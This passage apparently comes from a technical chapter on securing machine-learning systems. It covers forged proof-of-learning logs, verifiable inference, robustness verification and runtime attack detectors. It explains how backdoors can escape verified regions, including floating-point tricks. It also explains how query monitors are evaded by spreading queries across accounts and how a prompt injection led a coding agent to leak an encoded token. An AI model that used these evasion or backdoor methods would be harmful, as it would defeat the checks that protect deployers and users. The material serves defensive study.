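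Someone who has stolen a trained model can exploit this tolerance to claim they trained it. They need to forge a log that ends at the stolen weights but takes less compute to produce than real training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described the first such forgery, but the method worked only with loose settings, such as a 10% tolerance after 100 steps.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found forgeries that were cheaper and more reliable. Their team included all seven people who had proposed the method. In one attack, the forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen ones, fills the log with closely spaced points along it, and claims a learning rate near zero. The logged change g and the verifier's recomputed change g′ are then both smaller than δ/2, so

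‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖ < δ

and the log passes even if the verifier checks every step. Each forged change costs less than running the model once. In another attack, the forger computes five large, genuine changes in each pass and invents the rest. A verifier that checks only the five largest changes never examines an invented one.

Fang and colleagues blocked all known attacks by making the tolerance depend on the size of each change. They could not prove that this would stop new attacks, partly because nobody knows whether having the final weights reduces the computation needed to find a valid training path to them. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version that withstands attack as an open problem.

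Even an unforgeable proof would not rule out poisoning, because a model can learn from poisoned data through ordinary training steps. But the proof would commit the trainer to a particular dataset, which a buyer could search for poison.

### Verifying which data the trainer used

The method of Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, is meant to detect data that the trainer did not declare. At every training step, their software adds a signed record to a chain. The record contains hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. Storing all the weights each time would be too slow, so the software multiplies each table of weights θ by a fixed random matrix Q with few columns and hashes the result:

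fingerprint = hash(θQ)

A change that leaves θQ the same has to affect many weights at once, so it is easier to detect when the software repeats the step. The software repeats a random 1% of steps while training continues. For a model with 2 billion weights, the whole system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

If n steps used undeclared data, the chance of repeating at least one of them is

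1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the attacker puts one document in each of 250 training steps, the chance of detection is 92%. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly in their tests, and detection rates closely matched their theory. But an attacker might fit all 250 documents into one large batch, which would lower the chance to 1%, though the model might not learn the backdoor as well from a single step.

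The trainer also controls the computer that runs the recording software. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or imitate the disguised program that signs the records. This is a strong assumption, because in 2004 cryptographers broke the early design that Liu and Sharma cite for such programs. A cryptographic proof could replace the disguised program, but it would be slower.

### Checking a computation on someone else's machine

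If the software company rents access to a model, the provider could save money by secretly answering with a smaller one. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) gives this as a reason to demand proof of which model was used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the main ways to get that proof.

One way for a company to check what a provider's hardware computed is re-execution, in which a second provider runs the same job and the company compares the results. If the results differ, a referee can settle the dispute without repeating the whole job. The providers commit to hashes of their intermediate results, and a binary search finds the first operation where the hashes differ. For a million operations, this takes about 20 comparisons, and the referee then repeats only that operation. The method needs at least one honest provider, and all providers have to add numbers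 in the same order so that honest results match exactly.

Trusted hardware can avoid running the computation a second time. A special processor keeps the program and its data in protected memory, computes a hash of the program as it loads, and signs that hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The company checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. Attestation is already in commercial use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute service gives a machine its credentials only after checking its attestation. The slowdown also looks small, although the estimate of 99% of normal throughput in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a design for NVIDIA's H100 GPU, comes from simulation.

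A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, and the company does not have to trust a chip manufacturer. SafetyNets, which Ghodsi, Gu and Garg published in 2017, was an early system for checking neural networks mathematically. It did not hide the model, but like later systems it relied on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it.

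For example, suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

Checking a claimed product C = AB this way takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB in the usual way takes n³. In arithmetic with p possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. SafetyNets uses a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ᵐ terms to m short rounds of questions and answers, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

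SafetyNets handled networks of three or four layers built from additions and multiplications. Newer systems can handle other functions by listing each function's permitted input-output pairs in a table, then proving that every pair the model used is in the table.

Producing the proof is still slow. The prover must account for every intermediate number, usually in exact whole-number arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. In one system, proving a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model used a total of 2.9 TB of GPU memory. It fitted on one 80 GB GPU only because the prover worked through the layers one at a time.

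Xia and colleagues collected recent results, but differences in hardware and settings make them hard to compare directly. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT took 22 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. In August 2026, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on a single H100.

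That is fast enough for many uses, but noze points to some limits. Attestable's system accepted at most 16,000 tokens of context, a sixteenth of what the model can normally take, and it rounded the numbers in matrix multiplications to integers. The company had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not check its security.

| Method | What it establishes | Reported cost | Largest model reported |
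|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Another machine got the same result | About one extra run per full check | Any model that the second provider can run |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine chip loaded the expected program | 1% of throughput, in simulation | Depends on the chip's protected memory |
| Zero-knowledge proof, zkLLM | The committed weights gave this output | 803 seconds per 2,048-token pass | 13 billion weights |
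| Zero-knowledge proof, Attestable | The committed weights gave this output | Runs at 53 tokens per second | 31 billion weights |

None of these methods can show whether the computation was a good one to run. If a backdoored classifier classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the carmaker could still obtain a valid proof that the classifier computed that output correctly.

### Memory faults and physical attacks

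A company can verify a checkpoint and still get wrong answers if the weights change after loading. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed that one program could flip bits in another program's data on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. A single flip could cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and NVIDIA advises customers to turn it on, though it can slow a model by up to about 10% on the A6000. Signature checks and attestations made at loading give no protection because the file is correct. The carmaker could program the chip to hash the weights in memory at intervals, but a fault would affect the classifier until the next check. A second run on another machine would probably reveal any fault that changed the answer, and a zero-knowledge proof tied to the original weights would fail to verify.

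Someone with physical access can also attack the attestation. In TEE.fail (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with those keys can forge attestations, including ones for work supposedly protected by an NVIDIA GPU.

The manufacturers had not promised to stop this kind of attack. As noze reports, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. A company that relies on attestation therefore has to trust anyone who can open the server, possibly including employees of the provider it is trying to check. Good physical security at the data centre reduces the risk. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* adds random checks with zero-knowledge proofs and a procedure for challenging answers, so its design does not depend on the hardware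 alone.

### Verifying a full training run

Proofs of training are much further from practical use than proofs of single answers. VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning, took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues put that at about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) took 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four large GPUs. It also ties its proofs to a record of the data and can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. Both systems train only a small set of added weights and leave the base model fixed.

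Another kind of proof takes less computation because it skips the training steps and shows only that the finished model reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor chose. For a 13-billion-weight model, proving the main operations on one 512-token input took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model had been trained. A backdoored model could pass this check, as it can pass an ordinary accuracy test.

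Companies may also object to what a proof reveals. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training usually keep the data and weights private but expose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

If proving made all of training a thousand times as expensive, a $100 million run would cost $100 billion. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites a much higher overhead of about 500,000 times. It also notes that existing systems prove a whole-number approximation of the model. That may be acceptable for checking an answer, but an auditor of training wants to know that the GPUs performed the actual floating-point calculation.

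Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen pieces of a training run. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, the GPUs hash intermediate results from every layer. A device owned by the auditor records the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to fabricate a run. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer repeats them and proves that samples of the calculation match the published hashes. For a model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run.

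Nobody has built the system yet. Most of the estimated overhead comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The overhead could be much higher when engineers split individual layers across GPUs, as is common for large models, because the available settings for exactly repeatable results reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are increasingly important in leading systems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about three years, compared with six to ten for purpose-built verification chips.

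Random checks can also miss a small amount of poisoned data. If one step in a million used undeclared data and the auditor checks 1,000 of them, the chance of checking the altered step is 0.1%. Checking every step would close this gap but require the work that random checks are meant to avoid. Reliably catching a few altered steps in a full-scale training run with a practical amount of work is still an open problem.

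## Proving that a trained model resists a class of attacks

A proof of computation shows which model produced an answer, but not whether a slightly different input would have changed it. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that the output stays the same for every change within a stated limit, including changes that nobody has tried. To obtain one, an engineer has to

1. state the property as a formula,
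2. choose a method that suits the model,
3. run it, which gives a proof, a counterexample or no answer, and
4. check that the proof covers the system in use and not only its mathematical description.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) places this verification between training and deployment. If a property does not hold, the developers go back to the data or the training.

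### Stating the property

Suppose the sign classifier F correctly labels a photograph x* as a stop sign, and the carmaker wants that answer to survive any change of up to ε in each colour value. For every other label j, the classifier has to satisfy

F(x)_stop − F(x)_j > 0 for all x with |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε

Testing can't prove that a model resists a class of attacks, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A photograph of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 colour values. If an attacker can change each value by up to 3 levels out of 255, there are about 7⁶⁹¹² possible pictures, a number with more than 5,800 digits. A verifier is a program that analyses all of them together.

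*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard criteria for judging a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it can confirm every true property. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw, because an unsound verifier can approve a model that an attacker can fool, whereas an incomplete one sometimes gives no answer.

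### Bound propagation on a small network

The simplest sound method computes the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the engineer wants to prove that y is always above 0.7.

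The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [0.3, 0.7]. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and they are the ranges of h₁ and h₂. The lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂ is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂ is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Interval bounds therefore put y in [0.6, 1.4], and the property remains unproved.

The property is nevertheless true. The bound of 0.6 combines an h₁ that requires x₁ = 0.9 with an h₂ that requires x₁ = 1.1, and x₁ can't be both. A tighter method keeps track of where each value came from. It writes the inputs as x₁ = 1 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. Then

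h₁ = 1.5 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂
h₂ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂
y = 1 + 0.2e₂

The e₁ terms cancel, leaving the true range of y, [0.8, 1.2], which proves the property. A set written this way, as a centre plus independent steps in fixed directions, is called a zonotope. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, zonotopes represent a ReLU exactly if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input range includes zero, the method has to approximate.

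### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Changing the range of x₁ to [0.4, 0.8] creates that problem. The input of the second neuron, z = x₁ − x₂, now runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so ReLU bends in the middle of the range. Linear relaxation encloses the bent curve between straight lines. The upper line joins the curve's two end points:

h₂ ≤ (2/3)(z + 0.2)

Substituting this into y gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (2/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)

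The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where it is about 0.67. That is much better than the interval bound, which is now 0.4, but it still doesn't prove that y is above 0.7.

Branch-and-bound finishes the proof by splitting the problem at the bend. If z is positive, h₂ = z and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If z is negative or zero, h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.8. The property holds in both cases, so it holds everywhere.

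Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ of them. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Good bounds help because the verifier can close a whole branch once its bound is tight enough.

Reluplex, published in 2017, was an early complete verifier. It treated the network as a system of linear constraints and split a ReLU into its two cases only when it had to. Its test problem was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Later tools started with bounds that are quick to compute. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes one that starts with zonotopes and passes the resulting bounds to an exact solver if they are inconclusive.

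The current leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. When a ReLU's input z can be positive or negative, the line that bounds the ReLU from below can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes step by step to tighten the final bound. It also includes the condition for each split (z positive or z negative) in the bound calculation.

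### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

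The overall rate of 94% makes the results look better than they are, because almost a third of the problems concern networks with only about 4,000 weights. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the individual problem sets.

| Problem set | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
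| Indoor objects, tiny camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The original runs on the aircraft problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

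Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property for the largest network in the table, which has 138 million weights, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the tool left 77 of their problems unresolved because the functions inside transformers are harder to enclose between straight lines.

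The traffic-sign result matters most to the carmaker. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, although some of the properties allowed each pixel value to change by only 1. The networks are unusual because nearly all their weights are rounded to plus or minus one to save energy, and an ordinary classifier might do better. But the 36 counterexamples mean that these networks were fragile, and a better verifier would not have changed that. Even so, two of the three had classified more than 95% of the German test photographs correctly.

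Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, usually by adding a penalty for loose bounds, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained by recent methods of this kind to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. With a limit of 2 grey levels, the network with the higher provable robustness of the two classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable on 66.0%. With a limit of 8 grey levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

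Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. The errors include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. One new tool gave 955 wrong answers, and its developer blames a last-minute bug for its invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a problem set with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

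Other false proofs may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. No other tool found a valid counterexample, but the designers had already removed most of the pictures for which adversarial examples could be found, so this set was a poor test of soundness. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

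### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the engineer adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every colour value of a photograph, runs the classifier on many noisy copies, and takes the most common label as the answer. This avoids analysing the network's layers. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), the method scales to large transformers but requires retraining the classifier on noisy inputs.

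If the top label has a probability p of more than one half across all possible noise, the answer can't change for any alteration shorter than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this radius in 2019. The argument is that altering the photograph by a length d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to

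Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which is still above one half as long as d is less than r.

For example, suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values. An alteration of length 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.64/√3072, or about 0.012, which is about 3 grey levels out of 255.

If a small sticker covers 5 by 5 pixels and changes each of their 75 colour values by 100 grey levels, the alteration has a length of about 3.4, more than five times the radius.

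The engineer also has to estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "stop", the engineer can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.23 at that confidence. Using 100,000 copies would raise this maximum to 1.91.

A car processing 30 frames a second, with 1,000 copies of each, would have to run the classifier 30,000 times a second. At 99.9% confidence, the stated radius could be too large for up to about 108 frames an hour. Noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range also makes a small photograph of a sign very hard to read.

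### Valid proofs that leave out the attack

All these guarantees cover only changes up to a certain size. Evtimov and colleagues object that most relevant attackers can't make tiny changes to a model's input and aren't restricted to them. For example, someone with a sticker can't adjust every pixel by 3 grey levels, but can turn a few hundred pixels yellow. The paper concludes that the known defences, even those that haven't been broken, guarantee nothing about the attacks most likely to happen.

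As with the voting guarantee against poisoning, a stable answer can still be wrong. A robust classifier will keep labeling a stop sign projected onto a wall as a real one.

Some competition problems involve physical changes instead. The indoor-object networks in the table have to give the same answer when a camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of those 100 properties, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a second network generates sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier proves that the classifier reads all of them correctly. Several tools solved all 72 of these problems. The proofs cover real distortions only to the extent that the generating network reproduces them accurately.

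A backdoor can also sit outside the region that the proof covers. Suppose an attacker adds a third neuron to the small network:

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − 2), y = h₁ − h₂ − 10h₃

For x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1, h₃ is zero, so the proof that y is above 0.7 still holds. But when x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 0.5, y is −4. The trigger on a sign classifier can work the same way. The carmaker proves stability around its test photographs, but a photograph with a Post-it note on the sign is far outside the regions the proofs cover.

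By contrast, the signature-checking backdoor described earlier has a very small trigger in the lowest digits of the pixel values, so it makes the robustness property false around every photograph where the attacker's chosen answer differs from the normal one. A sound verifier could never prove the property there, but it would probably run out of time before finding the trigger, and the engineer would learn nothing from the timeout.

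### Differences between the proof and the deployed model

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this difference. They efficiently found inputs at which a network violated a robustness claim from a complete verifier, and they designed a network that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Szász and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that instead exploited rounding in the solver the verifier used.

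More careful arithmetic in the verifier solves only part of the problem. Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier can bound the exact result correctly and still be wrong about the deployed model, whose result depends on the precision of the numbers and, as in proof-of-learning, on the order of the additions. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

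An attacker can build a sum whose result depends on rounding into a network, and use that result to switch between two behaviours. The exact answer is 1, so the verifier proves that the network behaves well. On a chip that uses 32-bit numbers, the answer is 0 and the network misbehaves on most inputs. The computing environment triggers this backdoor, so the input photographs can be ordinary. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They knew of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary from run to run.

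The competition has a milder version of the problem. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could disprove it, and both could be counted as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

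The carmaker might be able to avoid this problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as an alternative with a known limit on rounding error. Whole-number sums also come out the same in any order, as long as no number grows too large for the format. Because the carmaker puts the same chip in every car, it can verify the rounded model that the chip will run, whereas a software company that rents processors may not know which ones it will get from one day to the next.

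The proof should also cover any steps before the classifier. If a car crops and resizes each camera frame, a limit on changes to the classifier's input differs from a limit on changes to the frame.

### What has been proved about language models

In 2021 most verification research still concerned small changes to images, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes. Work on text began with small recurrent models, which read one word at a time. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) covers the work from those models to DeepT, an early verifier for transformers.

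For recurrent models, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) computes how far an input can change at different distances back in a document. It rechecks part of the results for some model types with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that rounding can't create a false proof. It doesn't do this for two older types.

Researchers have so far proved properties of parts of a transformer model. In the sentence-classification problems in the table, for example, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses the list to decide, say, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The proofs apply to the small network but not to the language model. Each property covers a box of possible lists, including those for a sentence and its rewordings. The best tools settled all 1,080 properties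 and found 61% of them false.

Kezins and colleagues examined classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and verified only the last layer. They drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 known harmful prompts and computed the lowest score that any point in a box could get:

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The weights are wᵢ, side i of the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, and b is a constant. This is an interval bound, but it is exact here because there is only one sum and each value appears in it once.

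Every configuration tested, with one box or several, contained points that the classifier would have classified as harmless. This was partly inevitable because the classifier already scored some of the known harmful prompts far too low, and a box around a misclassified prompt can't pass verification. The method also can't turn these points back into text, so it doesn't give the developer new prompts to train on.

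*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by covering all 124 million weights of GPT-2. It checks whether the most likely next token stays the same when the input changes slightly. The check uses computed bounds for the 20 leading candidates, but for the other 50,000 or so tokens it relies on the largest change seen in 20 random trials, doubled for safety. An attacker doesn't choose changes at random, so this step is an estimate and the overall result is not a proof.

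Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They worked on single layers, mainly of GPT-2, and proved limits on how far a simplified stand-in for a layer can differ from the original when someone swaps words for synonyms. They propose to verify a model block by block. The proof would hold for the whole model if every possible output of each block fell inside the set of inputs verified for the next. The input sets they could verify are still too small for this, by a factor of five in one layer of GPT-2. There may also be little robustness to prove, since replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token 21% of the time.

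A different approach is to bound the probability that a model does something unsafe. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does this because existing estimates of rare behaviour come with no guarantee of accuracy. Such a bound would be more useful against accidents than against attacks, because the probability depends on which inputs are typical, and an attacker looks for an unusual input that causes the unsafe behaviour.

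### Writing a security property that a verifier can handle

ACAS Xu has five inputs with physical meanings, so engineers could write its properties from what they knew about aircraft. Resistance to stickers on signs can also be written as a formula, which requires the classifier to give the right answer for a patch of any colours in any position. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 1,521 possible positions on a photograph of 48 by 48, so the verifier would have to let 300 colour values vary over their full range 1,521 times per photograph. Current tools already leave some problems undecided when each value can change by only one grey level.

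It would be harder to prove that no text in a bug report can make the coding agent send an access token to an outsider. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ possible reports of 1,000 tokens. A proof limited to small changes doesn't help, because the attacker writes the entire report. A proof limited to synonym substitutions wouldn't cover an injected command either.

The output is also hard to define. The agent may take many steps, each depending on the result of the last. The attacker in the Gemini CLI case also wanted the token encoded so that an automatic search wouldn't recognise it. A formula that forbids printing the token would miss the encoded version, but one that forbids any output depending on the token would also block the agent's legitimate use of it. Researchers have to find a property that distinguishes theft from legitimate use, then prove it for a model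 at least 60 times the size of the largest network in the 2026 competition.

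## Detecting hostile inputs while the system runs

No current proof covers an attacker who can write a whole bug report or put any sticker on a sign, so the carmaker and the software company also need to look for attacks as they arrive. A detector scores how suspicious each input looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traffic. Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false unless the false positive rate is tiny.

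The main choice is what the detector reads, which can be single inputs, sequences of queries, the model's internal activity, or its outputs and actions. The company then uses its own harmless traffic to set the alarm threshold, decides what happens when an alarm goes off, and asks people who know how the detector works to try to evade it.

### Single inputs

The oldest detectors of hostile inputs try to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Some used a second network trained on both kinds of image. Others looked for unusual statistics in the image or the activations. Still others used blurring or randomness, on the idea that an altered image's label is less stable. These detectors usually require running one more network or running the classifier a few more times.

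Two of the second networks used to detect attacks caught at least 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about them. On small colour photographs, the same approach had to flag 40% of unaltered ones to catch 70% of altered ones. A carmaker would need far better figures, because at 30 frames a second even a 1% false positive rate means 1,080 false alarms an hour.

Prompt-injection classifiers do the same job for text. Most are small language models that developers fine-tune on harmless prompts and known attacks. The coding agent's program would pass each bug report and web page through the classifier before the main model reads it, which adds little delay because the classifier is much smaller.

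An injected instruction can look like ordinary office business, though. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that many successful attacks on these classifiers were neither obviously harmful nor clearly meant to override the user. A classifier strict enough to flag them would also flag many genuine documents. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, who probably include most of the people behind the 43 attacks Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub.

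A different design, Data Sentinel, tests how a text affects a model. It prompts a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. This method requires an extra model call for every document and detects only texts that stop the model from doing the test task.

### Sequences of queries

An attacker who can't see a model's weights often has to find an adversarial example by trial and error, by sending many slightly different versions of one picture. Each version may look harmless, but the sequence is unusual. In 2019 Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed that a service store a fingerprint e(q) of each customer's recent queries, designed so that similar pictures get similar fingerprints. It then measures the average distance from each new query to the k most similar earlier ones:

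d(q) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖e(q) − e(qⱼ)‖

A low value means that the customer keeps sending nearly the same picture, and the service raises an alarm.

Model theft leaves a different pattern because a thief needs to send varied queries. PRADA, a detector that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each query is from the nearest earlier query that got the same answer. For honest customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer do. In its developers' tests, it detected every theft method then known, with no false alarms. It would be less effective against a thief whose queries are spread out like those of honest customers.

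Query monitors add little delay but have to store and search a long history of queries. How often they raise false alarms depends on what customers normally do. A company that sends dashcam video to a cloud classifier would look like an attacker, because frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical.

An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. If an alarm goes off after 50 similar queries from one account, an attacker who needs 10,000 queries can avoid it by using 205 accounts. Pooling all customers' query histories would expose this attack, but many honest customers sending the same popular picture would also set off the alarm.

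Mixing in harmless queries weakened Eykholt and colleagues' simple query monitor, but attackers who adapt to a monitor can do much more. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues raised the success rate of trial-and-error attacks against recent monitors from almost 0% to almost 100%.

A query monitor also can't detect an attacker's trial runs if they happen on another system, so the company would receive only the finished attack. A thief can buy a car and query its classifier, and anyone can download the open-weight model behind the coding agent and test injections on their own machine.

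### The model's internal activity

A company that runs a model itself can also read its activations. A request that someone has reworded or translated looks different as text but may produce similar activations. The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe, which turns the activations h at one token into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Developers learn w and b from labelled examples. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced h. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use one in Anthropic's filter for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training they average w · h + b over consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't make a whole conversation look harmful.

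Probes trained on a broad topic tend to raise false alarms. One trained on hate speech, for example, may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, instead detect 23 narrower elements of a model's behaviour, such as making a threat or discussing tax, and combine them into rules. An engineer sets the system up as follows:

1. Write or generate a few hundred short texts that express each element.
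2. Ask the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and record its activations.
3. Train a small network to recognise the elements from the activations.
4. Write rules that combine the elements and state what to do when a rule applies.

The rule for phishing, for instance, applies when the model is creating content that contains instructions to click on something or hand something over, or that concerns personal information. Engineers can change a rule without retraining anything and share rules as text. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) compares these rules to the shared rules of Snort and YARA, two established tools for signature detection, and describes GAVEL as still a research project.

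GAVEL's accuracy averaged 96% across nine kinds of misuse, with harmful and harmless conversations weighted equally. It flagged almost none of the harmless conversations on related subjects. On two collections of ordinary conversations, its false positive rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. At those rates, a service with 100,000 conversations a day would get 8,800 or 800 false alarms. GAVEL added a delay of 0.21 milliseconds per token, or about a fifth of a second for a 1,000-token answer that takes 32 seconds to write.

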